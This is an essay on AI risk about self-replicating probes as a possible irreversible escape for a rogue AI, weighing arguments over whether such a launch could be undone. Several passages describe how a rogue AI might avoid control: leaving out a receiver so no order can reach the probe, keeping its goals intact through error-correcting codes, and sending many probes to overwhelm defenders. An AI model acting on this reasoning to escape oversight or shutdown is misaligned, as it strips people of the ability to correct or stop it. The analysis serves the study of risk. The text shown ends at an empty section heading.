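# Interstellar self-replicating probes as an irreversible escape for a rogue AI

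## What a self-replicating probe is and why it could not be called back

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from material it finds. It would fly to another star, land on an asteroid or a small moon, mine and refine what it needed, and eventually send out new probes able to do the same. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could copy itself. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, note that the idea remains hypothetical after decades of proposals. Claims about it therefore rest on known physics, engineering estimates and argument.

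Self-replicating probes matter to the study of AI risk because a rogue AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and acts outside human control, might launch one. If it got a working probe out of the solar system, people could destroy every computer on Earth and still not be rid of the AI. Some writers conclude that nobody could ever undo such a launch. Others doubt that, and part of the disagreement arises because "irreversible" can mean several things.

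### What makes an AI "rogue", and why it might leave

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. This includes an AI that does exactly what a murderous builder intended. For an interstellar escape, the loss of control matters more than the harm. If an AI left to hoard iron around a distant star and never hurt anybody, most people would not call it a catastrophe, but nobody on Earth could make it stop.

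Loss of control on that scale is itself a hypothesis. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, a summary of the expert review called the International AI Safety Report, describes it as one or more AI systems operating beyond anyone's control, with control very hard or impossible to regain. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists some of the abilities this would require, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. An interstellar mission would also require long-term planning.

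Bengio's account also suggests why a rogue AI might leave Earth. Whatever goal a system has, understanding and controlling its surroundings usually helps, so it may adopt both as subgoals that nobody gave it. Staying in operation also helps, and the means of shutting it down are all on Earth. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examined three emergency measures against a rogue AI that had already spread around the globe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area; a worldwide internet shutdown; and the use of specialised AI tools against the rogue system. None of these would affect a computer orbiting another star.

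### How a machine can copy itself

In von Neumann's design, a machine copies itself by using its plan twice, first as instructions to follow and then as something to copy. The plan therefore doesn't need to contain a plan of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the simplest version, a machine on a grid of squares. The machine is a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail 150,000 squares long, and the tail holds a coded description of the box without its tail. The box first follows the code step by step to turn the inert squares around it into a second box. It then copies the tail square by square, without interpreting the code, and attaches the copy to the second box.

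Von Neumann's machine shows that self-replication is logically possible, but building a probe that can do it is a separate engineering problem. His machine works on a grid of identical blank squares, whereas a probe would have to work with rock and ice. It would have to mine, refine and manufacture, generate power, land and take off again, and steer itself throughout. Borgue and Hein estimate that a small probe using near-term technology could replicate about 70 per cent of its own mass. The rest, mainly microchips, would have to come from home. Such probes would stop replicating when the chips ran out, so the escape scenario requires probes that can make the remaining 30 per cent too.

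The second obstacle they named in 2020 was that no AI could then run mines and factories without help from Earth. This may be the smaller problem for a rogue AI, since an AI able to plan the mission could presumably have a copy of itself run them.

Only part of the spacecraft needs to survive the trip. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) distinguishes the seed (Freitas's term), which arrives and starts building copies, from the probe, which is the seed plus engines, fuel and shielding. Estimates of the seed's mass range from 30 grams to 500 tonnes, which shows how unsettled the engineering is. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples, a large library and an onboard factory would also count as a self-replicating probe, though they think it a poor design.

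### One mission, from launch to launch

Freitas worked out a complete mission, with numbers, for a probe called REPRO. He based it on Project Daedalus, a 1970s design by the British Interplanetary Society for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. Because REPRO has to stop at its destination instead of flying past, nearly everything about the ship is different.

REPRO takes on fusion fuel in orbit around Jupiter, then fires its largest stage for four years to reach 12 per cent of *c*, the speed of light. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a fixed launcher accelerates the probe with either a laser or a coilgun (a long barrel of electromagnets), so the probe carries no engine or fuel for speeding up.

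The probe then coasts, for 43 years in REPRO's case, and very little needs to happen on board. The main danger is dust, because at a large fraction of *c* even a speck hits with explosive force. Armstrong and Sandberg deal with this mainly by sending spare probes.

Braking is harder than launching because there is no equipment at the destination to help, so the seed must carry whatever slows it down for the whole journey. REPRO drops its empty first stage, turns around and fires its two remaining stages for about four years to slow to less than 10 kilometres a second. Armstrong and Sandberg mention magnetic sails, which would push against the magnetic field at the destination, but their main calculations assume ordinary rockets.

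Where the seed lands depends on what it needs. REPRO's fusion fuel comes from the atmosphere of a giant planet, so Freitas lands the seed on a small moon of such a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer an asteroid because a seed is most likely to find one in any system. Their seed might crawl on many legs to set out its first solar collectors, and draw minerals from the rock as roots do.

The seed first builds more machinery of its own kind, because more machines can finish the rest of the work sooner. Freitas allows 500 years for the seed to grow into a full factory and another 500 for the factory to build one new REPRO, fuelled and ready to launch. Later designs assume much faster growth.

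Launching new probes onward completes the replication cycle. Freitas's factory launches one probe every five centuries. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a settled system launching probes at a great many targets almost at once, and call the number of targets the fan-out.

The flight takes 51 of the roughly 1,050 years in Freitas's cycle. For the other 95 per cent or so, the probe stays in one place and mines. That matters to anyone trying to stop it, because a small, dark probe in flight would be harder to find. Faster building or a longer trip would reduce the proportion of the cycle it spends in one place.

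Freitas wrote that nobody had done a detailed design study for a starship of REPRO's size and that its ultimate feasibility remained unknown. Armstrong and Sandberg likewise say that self-replication and spacecraft that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light are beyond present human ability, though they know of no theoretical reason why they should remain so. This is weaker than the claim that someone could build such a probe soon, which arguments about rogue AI tend to depend on.

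### What happens to an order sent after it

Radio travels at the speed of light, and NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* states that nothing in the universe travels faster. A signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars. On 18 November 2026, Voyager 1, launched in 1977, became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth. *Voyager 1 reaches one light-day from Earth* (Boucher, 2026) reports that NASA could confirm the crossing only the next day, when the probe's signal arrived. A command now takes a day to reach the probe, and the reply takes another day. Engineers usually wait to learn whether one command has worked before they send the next, according to *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (Greenwood, 2026).

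Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.37 light-years away, about 1,600 times as far as Voyager 1. A command from Earth to a probe there would take 4.37 years to arrive, and a reply would take just as long.

The calculation is slightly different for a probe still in flight, because the radio signal has to catch up with a moving target. The signal always gains on the probe because it travels faster. If the probe travels at speed *v* and Earth sends an order *T* years after launch, the order reaches the probe *T* / (1 − *v*/*c*) years after launch, if the probe is still under way. At half the speed of light, an order sent one year after launch reaches the probe two years after launch. The table follows a probe to Alpha Centauri at that speed, leaving out the time spent speeding up and braking.

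| Event | Years after launch |
|---|---|
| Last moment at which Earth can send an order that reaches the probe in flight | 4.37 |
| The probe arrives | 8.74 |
| Light from the arrival reaches Earth | 13.11 |
| An order sent on seeing that light reaches the seed | 17.48 |
| Earth can learn whether the order worked | 21.85 |

If Earth waits to see the seed arrive before sending its first order, the seed will have had almost nine years to build by the time the order reaches it.

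Delay alone does not put a probe beyond control, though. Radio signals take about a day to reach Voyager, and it still carries out commands. The physicist Frank Tipler wrote in 1980, in a passage quoted in *More Recent Developments*, that a self-replicating probe "can be instructed by radio" after arrival to build the latest devices. Commands would take four years to reach a probe four light-years away, but a probe designed to follow them could still be controlled.

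Communication delay forces the builder to leave decisions to the probe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (Centauri Dreams, 2019) recounts that the Daedalus team assumed their craft would run and repair itself without intervention from Earth. A machine that must build an industry on an unknown moon needs far more discretion than one flying past. Such discretion can go wrong even when the builder means well. In *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences* (2013), Michaud, a former American diplomat, warns starship planners that radiation could alter the probe's software during the journey, or that the probe could override its programming. A correction would take years to reach the probe, and the senders would wait years more to learn whether it had complied. Michaud advises never giving such machines the ability to reproduce.

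Before launch, a careful builder can limit how many generations of copies a probe can produce. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, models such a limit on the caps at the ends of chromosomes, which shorten each time a cell divides. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes his scheme. The machine's memory ends in a tail of blank memory cells, and one is lost with each copying. Once the tail is gone, further copying removes working instructions, so the length of the tail fixes the number of generations.

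A rogue AI would have no reason to fit such a tail, or to build a probe that takes orders from Earth. Its probe could ignore a command to stop, which would arrive 4.37 years after it was sent. The AI could also leave out the receiver, so that no one could deceive or hack the probe by radio.

### Four things "irreversible" can mean

The best supported of the four meanings is that no one can recall the probe. If the sender does not want it recalled, this follows almost directly from what a probe is, even if the probe is slow.

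A probe that cannot be called back might still be caught, depending on its speed, the pursuer's speed and the time between the two launches. Armstrong and Sandberg describe fugitives who leave for the edge of the reachable universe so close to the speed of light that by the time anyone works out their direction, it is too late to catch them. They find this more plausible for a civilisation already spread over several stars. A probe bound for Alpha Centauri has to stop there, so a pursuer that fails to catch it on the way can still follow it there.

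The third meaning of "irreversible" is that no one can dislodge the colony a pursuer would find on arrival. By this point, speed matters less than how much industry each side has and how hard it is to take a star system compared with holding one. "Irreversible" may be too strong a word here. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control is impossible from those in which it is extremely costly. A probe without a receiver is impossible to recall, but removing a colony might only be extremely costly, and a civilisation with many star systems might decide to do it anyway.

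Last, it may be impossible to repair the damage. This is the meaning that would make a launch a point of no return, after which no later effort could recover what was lost, and it does not follow from the other three. If nobody could ever remove the colony, but it stayed at one star and left its neighbours alone, the loss would be one system among the Milky Way's some 250 billion stars. If a fleet destroyed the colony a thousand years later, after it had wiped out a living world and sent its own probes to other stars, that would not restore the world or stop the probes already sent.

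## How the fear of runaway probes became an argument about AI

For most of its history, the fear of self-replicating probes had little to do with AI. Scientists worried that a probe would make errors when copying itself, or that another civilization's probes would arrive here. Writers on AI risk kept most of that reasoning, but in their version the probe works correctly and a human-built AI sends it.

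### Copying machines and killing machines

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could make something as complicated as itself, since a factory is normally more complicated than its products. He designed a universal constructor, which can build any machine, including itself, from a description and the necessary parts. The design is laid out on a grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states. ideonexus' *Are We Von Neumann Machines?* shows a later machine of the same kind, with its tape of instructions extending to the right. Arthur Burks completed and published von Neumann's work in 1966, nine years after von Neumann died.

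The design also shows that copying faults matter most when they affect the tape. A machine with a broken part can still build a sound successor, because it builds from the tape. But a wrong symbol on the tape goes to every descendant, because the machine copies the tape without interpreting it. Von Neumann noted the parallel with mutation in a 1948 lecture. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that he never applied his ideas to spacecraft.

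Science fiction writers imagined runaway self-replicating machines in the 1950s and 1960s. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", which *Galaxy* magazine published in November 1955, an automated factory fires off pellets full of microscopic machinery, which starts to build a small copy of the factory. One character wonders whether some of the pellets could reach escape velocity and spread such factories through the universe. In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began to appear in 1963, the berserkers are enormous armed machines left over from a war between two species that both died out. They can build more of their own kind, and they still follow an order to destroy all life.

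"Berserker" now means any self-replicating probe that destroys life or civilisations, whether its builders intended that or a copying error caused it.

### The argument from an empty solar system

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if spacefaring civilisations were common, some of them would have reached Earth by now. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), advances in computing led the physicist Frank Tipler to extend the argument to von Neumann's machines. In his 1980 paper, "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist", Tipler argued that a civilisation with the technology would have good reasons to launch a self-replicating probe, and that the probe's descendants would fill the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Because no such probes are here, he concluded that no such civilisation has ever existed in the Galaxy.

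Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, restated the case with round numbers. A probe using present rockets would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, and its descendants would reach every system in the Galaxy within 100 million years. At a tenth of *c*, they would need a few million years. The 100-million-year figure looks too low. Reaching the nearest star in 40,000 years implies a speed of about one ten-thousandth of *c*, and at that speed it takes a billion years to cross a disc 100,000 light-years wide. The argument still holds, because a billion years is less than a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

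Tipler stressed that all this would come "for the cost of a single probe". One launch by one civilisation is enough, so the argument is hard to rebut by explaining why most civilisations would stay at home. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the point beyond the Galaxy with a model that has only three parameters: how often expansion starts, how fast it spreads, and how early it could begin. Kipping calls the expansion an "infection", meaning anything that spreads by itself and leaves a region without observers. With infections spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be infected today if more than about one galaxy in a million had produced one.

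*Physics Today* carried a short version of Tipler's argument in April 1981 and printed readers' replies the following March, under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. One reader, Jonathan Katz, objected that the whole argument relied on the unproved assumption that self-reproducing machines can be built. He wrote that nothing people had built was any closer to reproducing itself than an abacus, and that they might never build a machine that could. In that case, the Galaxy could be full of civilisations that talk to each other by radio.

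Katz's objection also matters for AI risk. If self-replicating probes are feasible, as Tipler argues, their absence from the solar system suggests that nobody else has been around to launch one. But the solar system would look just as empty if such probes were impossible, so we can't tell from their absence alone whether a rogue AI could launch one.

It isn't certain that the solar system is empty of probes, either. Freitas argued in 1983 that the observations could at best rule out civilisations with "rapacious, cancer-like" technology visible from far away. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, accepts Tipler's conclusion but concedes that astronomers haven't mapped the solar system finely enough to exclude undetected probes. To find human-sized objects among some 10,000 candidate asteroids, they would need images with a resolution of 10 centimetres.

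Another of the *Physics Today* letters, by the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford, is much closer to the present worry. Benford wrote that even if Tipler's probes worked, no template would guarantee perfect copying, and cosmic rays would keep altering the machines. A probe's motives might change, and its descendants might compete with their makers for raw materials, or a deranged one might come home to destroy the biosphere. Benford expected a wise society to keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs, or about a thousand light-years. But an order would take about a thousand years to travel that far, so the restraint would have to be built into the probe from the start.

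### How many doublings it takes to consume a galaxy

Carl Sagan and William Newman made the same objection at length in their 1983 paper "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". They thought Tipler had underestimated his probes, which would turn the whole Galaxy into more probes in about two million years if they kept doubling unchecked. Any species clever enough to build one would foresee this and decide against it. On this view, we see no probes because aliens have chosen not to build them, and aliens might still be numerous.

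The fear is based on exponential growth, since one probe becomes 2<sup>*n*</sup> probes after *n* doublings. The table assumes that each probe has a mass of 1,000 tonnes, Tipler's figure for the payload.

| Doublings | Number of probes | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a million tonnes of machinery |
| 38 | 275 billion | One for every star in the Galaxy, with some to spare |
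| 63 | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | More mass than the Earth |
| 81 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | More mass than the Sun |
| 119 | 6.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> | More mass than 250 billion Suns |

The probes would have to double about once every 17,000 years to fit 119 doublings into two million years. Freitas's REPRO is much faster, needing roughly 1,050 years for a full cycle. At that rate, 119 doublings would take only 125,000 years, but probes travelling at a tenth of *c* would need a million years to cross the Galaxy, and even light takes 100,000. Probes in the middle of the settled region would run out of material long before those at the edge reached fresh stars. Doubling therefore describes the early stages well but not the late stages, when travel time limits growth.

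The table also shows that the two sides disagreed about whether the probes would stop copying themselves once every star had one. Tipler's can stop at that point, after about 38 doublings, while Sagan and Newman's continue for another 81. To stop there, a probe would only need to check each system for an existing probe before copying itself. Whether the probes would explore the Galaxy or consume it then depends on whether later copies keep that rule.

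Prudence is a weak explanation for the silence. Ellery objects that a sociological explanation has to hold for every civilisation, and Kipping reports that other astronomers call the assumption that they all behave alike the "monocultural fallacy". A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that governments built huge numbers of nuclear weapons although using them would be suicidal. If one species in a thousand built the probes, the restraint of the others would make no difference.

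Tipler also thought the fear of losing control was inconsistent. In his 2007 paper, he calls intelligent probes our "mind children" and says the same worry applies to our biological descendants, who won't be *Homo sapiens* in the far future and may be good or bad by our standards. That argument may be fair over millions of years, but it is less persuasive for a machine whose goals already differ from ours at launch.

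### Tipler's answer: engineer the errors out

According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011), Tipler conceded in his original paper that mutation was a danger. He answered that probes, unlike evolved organisms, have designers, who could build in restrictions so deep that any altered copy would never start working.

Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. The parent computes a number from the full set of instructions and passes it on, and the offspring computes it again from its own copy. If the two numbers differ, the offspring doesn't switch on.

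Engineers can also design the machine to correct errors, not just detect them. One of Ellery's examples is the Golay code, which stores 12 bits of data as 23 bits and can correct up to three wrong bits. The 11 extra bits have 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, possible patterns, which is exactly the number of ways that none, one, two or three of the 23 bits can be wrong (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771). Each of these errors has its own pattern, so the machine can tell which bits to flip back. Designers can nest such codes inside one another and keep several copies of the program, though this takes more memory.

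Errors would also have few chances to build up in any one line of descent. If each probe makes two copies and stays in service, the number of probes triples each generation, and 24 generations are enough for the whole Galaxy.

Wiley tries to estimate the remaining risk by comparing it with cancer. To fill the Galaxy, probes would have to copy themselves about 100 billion times. A human body's cells divide about 100,000 times as often as that in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. If probes were only as well protected as human cells, the risk of one runaway line in the whole Galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

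This comparison is loose because it assumes that copying an entire industrial machine, after decades of exposure to cosmic rays, goes wrong no more often than cell division. Even so, Tipler's side seems to have the stronger argument about random errors, though some researchers still expect mutations to accumulate until the probes stop working. Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations might build probes that hunt other probes, but Kipping cites later modelling in which such hunters hardly reduce the number of their prey.

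Neither side emphasized that error correction preserves whatever the builder wrote. If the rule for stopping contains a mistake, or fails in a kind of star system that nobody tested it for, every probe will inherit the same flaw. Error correction will also preserve the instructions of a builder who never wanted the probes to stop.

Wiley comes close to this case but sets it aside. He lists three ways a "cancerous" probe might arise: a malevolent species releases one on purpose, a reckless species builds a crude one, or a very advanced species builds a brilliant one for peaceful exploration. He thinks Sagan and Newman had the reckless species in mind and Tipler the advanced one, and he dismisses the malevolent species because neither side was considering it. He also argues that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans running wild across the Galaxy, we shouldn't imagine it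 of a brilliant probe. That is reassuring only if intelligence and good aims go together, which people who worry about misaligned AI deny.

### One malicious sender is enough

In 1983, the year of Sagan and Newman's reply, the physicist and novelist David Brin reviewed the possible explanations for the silence in a paper called "The Great Silence". One of them was "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that home in on radio signals and destroy whoever is sending them. Their builders might have wanted no rivals, or the machines might have changed along the way. Brin found the idea disturbing because it fitted the evidence so well. It doesn't require every civilisation to make the same choice, because a single launch would be enough.

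The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross gave the idea its best-known form in 2015. He called the senders "griefers", an online-gaming term for players who spoil the game for others because they enjoy it. Earlier writers had looked for a strategic motive or a fault in the machine. Stross needed neither, because in a large enough population of civilisations somebody may send the probes out of spite.

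In *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, Cooper describes a four-step method. The griefers build a self-replicating probe. At each suitable star, it takes the planets apart and turns them into a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors that orbit the star and capture much of its light, partly to power computers. The computers then search nearby stars for oxygen in a planet's atmosphere or for artificial radio signals. If they find life, the swarm directs the star's whole output at the planet as a laser beam with a range of hundreds of light-years.

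According to Cooper, the beam could destroy an Earth-sized planet in less than an hour. An hour is too short to blow the planet apart, which would take as much energy as the Sun puts out in about a week. Killing everything on it would be far quicker. The Sun puts out enough energy in ten seconds to boil away the oceans, if all of it reached them.

Stross suggested that griefers might be the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents nearly all matter in the universe from becoming a lasting, expanding civilisation. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He equated griefers with berserkers and doubted that they would stay as Stross described them. He argued that probes that only watch and kill leave most of the Galaxy's resources unused, so sooner or later some would try switching to rapid growth in a region they controlled. Once that worked, the others could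 hardly stop them. Griefers would therefore be unlikely to stay quiet for billions of years, and a galaxy of growing ones would not look like ours.

Hanson's reply is an argument against griefers as an explanation of the silence, but a much weaker one against the claim that one malicious launch could be a disaster, since probes that grow are more dangerous to nearby civilisations than probes that wait. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected more directly that a berserker has to get close to something important before it can do harm, and that the heat from its replication would reveal it to an established civilisation.

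### An AI in the sender's place

Before Stross's post, writers had begun to consider that a rogue AI might expand through space. Alexander (2014), in *Don’t fear the Filter*, considers unfriendly AI and alien exterminators as separate candidates for the Great Filter and rejects both. He finds it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilisation would lose control of its AI, and he thinks superintelligent civilisations should be able to detect and neutralise exterminators.

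*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (also published as a forum post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*) rejects the AI explanation for a different reason. If AIs regularly wiped out civilisations like ours, the AIs would still be there, and we would see them or they would have wiped us out already. This is Tipler's argument applied to AIs, and it has the same gaps. Very fast probes could be hard to see coming. If one leaves a star 1,000 light-years away at 99 per cent of *c*, the light from its launch reaches us only about ten years before the probe does. The argument also doesn't rule out a rogue AI from Earth, because if there are no other civilisations, ours could still produce the first.

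Putting an AI in the sender's place also reversed the argument about copying errors. The standard example of a misaligned AI is one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. On the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about what would happen to the probes in *The Last Paperclip*. One thought natural selection would favor probes that put survival ahead of paperclips, and that these would kill the rest. Another replied that evolution doesn't happen automatically. It needs copying, inherited variation and selection, and little changes if the variation is too small or the cycle too slow.

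The second reader could have cited Tipler. A rogue AI would want every copy to keep its goal, and it could use the same checksums and codes as anybody else. Sagan and Newman saw faithful copying as the safe outcome, but it is the danger for someone worried about a rogue AI. A copying error might even help, although nobody could choose which errors occurred.

By June 2025, the two subjects appeared on one list. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) includes both self-replicating machines and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the threats that could ruin a galaxy-wide civilisation. It quotes Stross to explain self-replicating machines. Stone is certain that both threats are possible. He gives a 75 per cent chance that self-replicating machines would end a galactic civilisation if somebody released them, and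 80 per cent for superintelligence. These figures are only what he calls his best guesses.

The two entries are linked because a hostile AI could use everything else on the list, including the probes. Stone suggests a possible motive other than spite. People might create an AI to eliminate suffering on an astronomical scale, and it might conclude that the way to do so is to eliminate everything that can suffer. Such an AI need not care about its own survival, which would make it hard to deter.

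Stone then takes "one is enough" further than Stross did. If each of *N* star systems has an independent chance *p* of starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With ten million systems and a one-in-a-million chance for each, that chance is above 99.99 per cent. Stone adds that it also rises with time, so disaster is close to certain in the long run.

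The formula is right, but the conclusion depends on the risk staying above some fixed level. If the risk were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total over all time would be less than 2 per cent. A civilisation that learned from experience, or that settled new systems only under common safeguards, might reduce its risk in roughly this way. A commenter on the essay's forum page disputed an earlier step, arguing that self-replicating probes don't threaten a whole galaxy because a civilisation can defend itself against them. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage in a war between star systems.

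Stone's scenario differs from an AI escaping from Earth. His hostile superintelligence could arise anywhere in a galaxy that people have already settled, and his main advice is to delay settlement until someone has worked out how to govern it. He thinks governing it may require an aligned superintelligence that watches every star system. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) revisits possible solutions and adopts another blogger's name for the problem, the "Vulnerable Universe hypothesis". An AI escaping from Earth would launch its probes before any such settlement, when the defenders have only one planet and no aligned superintelligence to keep watch.

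Astronomers have also brought AI into the discussion. Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* lists AI-powered self-reproducing machines as one form Kipping's "infection" could take. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that civilisations that survive long enough will have AI running their industry in space, and that this industry may spread without being easy to see. The paper treats Sagan and Newman's warning as important but says its hypothesis doesn't depend on unconstrained copying. A rogue AI's probes might also copy themselves within limits, and could take every star they were sent to take while following their stopping rules exactly.

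Making a rogue AI the sender weakens the argument from prudence more than the other arguments. Sagan and Newman expected builders to hold back because the probes might return and destroy the builders' home. But people on Earth may be trying to shut a rogue AI down, and a copy at another star would be out of their reach. Any restraint would have to come from the AI's own interests. It might worry, as Benford did on the builders' behalf, that its copies would change and become rivals.

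## Four views of what one successful launch would mean

Writers disagree about what would follow if that worry doesn't deter the AI and a working probe leaves the solar system. Some think the launch would determine most of the future. Others think somebody could still destroy the probe or its colony, that the colony would get only part of space, or that the contest would already be over by the time the probe left.

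Most of these writers were thinking about wars between galaxies or about human settlers, so applying their conclusions to a rogue AI's first probe takes some adjustment. JordanStone, who warned that interstellar travel would probably doom the long-term future, has supplied arguments for all four views, so the writers don't divide into four camps.

### The launch is a point of no return

The case for irreversibility has five premises and a conclusion.

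1. A rogue AI wants to send a self-replicating probe to another star.
2. It can build and launch one before anyone stops it.
3. Nobody catches or disables the probe before its seed starts building.
4. The seed grows into an industry that sends out more probes.
5. Nobody can dislodge the colonies that result.
6. So people, and any AI that shares their aims, permanently lose a large share of the future.

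The first premise looks plausible for almost any goal, because a distant copy would be safe and would have a whole star system's material to work with. As for the second, Stone thinks humanity could "quite easily" start colonising every reachable galaxy if it wanted to. An AI better at engineering than people presumably could too.

The AI also doesn't have to rely on a single spacecraft. Suppose it sends 100 probes, and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. If those chances are independent, the defenders have only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of stopping all 100. They would do much better if one good tracking system could find every probe, but the rest of the argument still requires only one missed probe.

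Exponential growth is the main reason to think a colony would soon be too strong for a latecomer. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a later essay by Stone, calculated that a million-tonne industry that doubled every month would match the mass of Mercury in about four years, if waste heat and similar limits didn't slow it down. Starting from a 500-tonne seed, the heaviest that Armstrong and Sandberg list, would add only eleven months, so a pursuer who arrived five years after the seed could face machinery with the mass of a planet.

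The best support for the fifth premise is an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge (2025) imagined a war between two equally advanced civilisations, each filling its own galaxy, and concluded that an established one would be extremely hard to dislodge. He therefore thinks it very important for a young civilisation to settle as much as it can early. Wiblin, who retold the analysis on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, added that a settlement phase of a few million years would fix almost entirely who owns what for billions of years afterwards. Neither was discussing a single probe from Earth, and Millidge expects the defender's advantage to be much smaller between neighbouring stars.

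Stone comes closest to stating the whole argument. In a reply to a commenter, he wrote that just one mission able to spread to further stars leads almost inevitably to a galactic civilisation. He added that people would then have to catch up with that civilisation to be secure, which would be hard if it had self-replicating probes. He was thinking of human missions sent in haste, but a rogue AI's probe would fit his description of the mission better, since spreading is the reason for sending it. Stone also recalls the political scientist Daniel Deudney arguing that even a self-sustaining colony on Mars would be a point of no return, because it would grow apart from Earth and Earth could not control it.

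*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* reaches a similar conclusion from the defenders' side. It assumes a world with several superintelligent AIs, some of which protect people and answer to companies, police forces or governments. Those institutions may not want to settle space or may lack the mandate to do so. If a hostile AI then escapes into space, it has all the material there to itself. It could build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, and defenders who had stayed at home could neither fend off the attack nor recover from it. The post's general rule is that defenders must control enough resources to beat any weapon that somebody could build from the resources they have left alone. Defenders who stayed in one solar system would have far too few if a rogue colony could expand into the rest of the Galaxy.

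The conclusion also assumes that the colony keeps spreading, since people would lose very little if it took only one star, and that people still had a large share of the future to lose when the probe left. Each assumption has critics, as does the premise that nobody catches the probe, though both assumptions seem natural if one pictures an AI escaping from a world that humans otherwise control.

### People could still undo the launch

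The simplest reason to doubt premise 3 is that a probe has to stop at its destination, while a missile sent after it doesn't. A pursuer with the same technology could leave out the brakes and the seed and design the missile only for speed. Even a missile that cruised no faster than the probe would gain on it once the probe began to slow down.

Such a missile is a relativistic kill vehicle, a projectile that travels at a large fraction of *c* and destroys by impact alone. Millidge considers these the right weapon against a moving target because they can carry sensors and small thrusters. The sender only has to aim at roughly the right region, and the missiles use up-to-date information to find the exact target as they approach. He thinks engineers could already write the basic guidance software.

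The pursuer might not need a direct hit. Millidge says a defender facing a fast projectile only has to blind it or push it slightly off course, because space is so empty that it will then almost certainly hit nothing. He thinks a ship that has to land and build is more fragile, since it could be crippled by damage that a solid projectile would survive. A rogue AI's probe would be such a ship, and if a laser or a cloud of debris ruined its brakes, it would fly past its target star.

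Some probes could be even easier to stop. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a craft that relies on lasers in the solar system to speed up and slow down. A rival who came to dominate the solar system could block the beam late in the journey, and the craft would fly past Alpha Centauri.

A pursuer may also benefit from leaving later, because technology keeps improving after the probe has left. Stone argues that a human ship launched in the next couple of decades would be slow, so a faster one could overtake it despite leaving many years later. For instance, a probe travelling at 5 per cent of *c* needs 87 years to reach Alpha Centauri, while a craft at 50 per cent needs less than nine, so it could leave 78 years later and still get there first. Stone therefore doubts that launching an interstellar mission has to be the point of no return. He imagines the second ship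 inviting the first settlers to share a system of government, which he thinks would probably work. A rogue AI would presumably decline, and the second ship would have to use force.

A pursuer that missed the probe in flight could attack the colony while it was young. In his later essay, Stone writes that the first to reach a star would probably arrive no more than a few years before the next. That leaves little time to build protective debris clouds or other advanced defences, and he expects fights between spacecraft to strongly favour the attacker. He guesses that the colony would stay vulnerable for about 20 years, until it had a basic Dyson swarm. Someone could therefore accept that a mature colony is permanent and still think that a new one could be destroyed.

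A reader of *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* made a related point about an AI closer to Earth. The reader argued that defenders on Earth could wreck a giant laser in space with a much cheaper projectile, because large structures in space are thin and break easily. The reader expected the defenders to have the advantage until the AI had far more energy. The reply was that this was true, but an AI further out could still gather enough energy to win. That possibility gives people who think a launch can be undone a reason to act quickly.

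They do have to assume that somebody on Earth notices the launch and can still act. Sharmake, a commenter on Stone's first essay, was optimistic about this because he expected AI to advance so quickly that rogue spacefarers would have very little time to get beyond the control of the civilisation they had left. He was picturing a superintelligence already in charge at home, which would be much better at pursuing them than today's space agencies.

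### The loss would be real but limited

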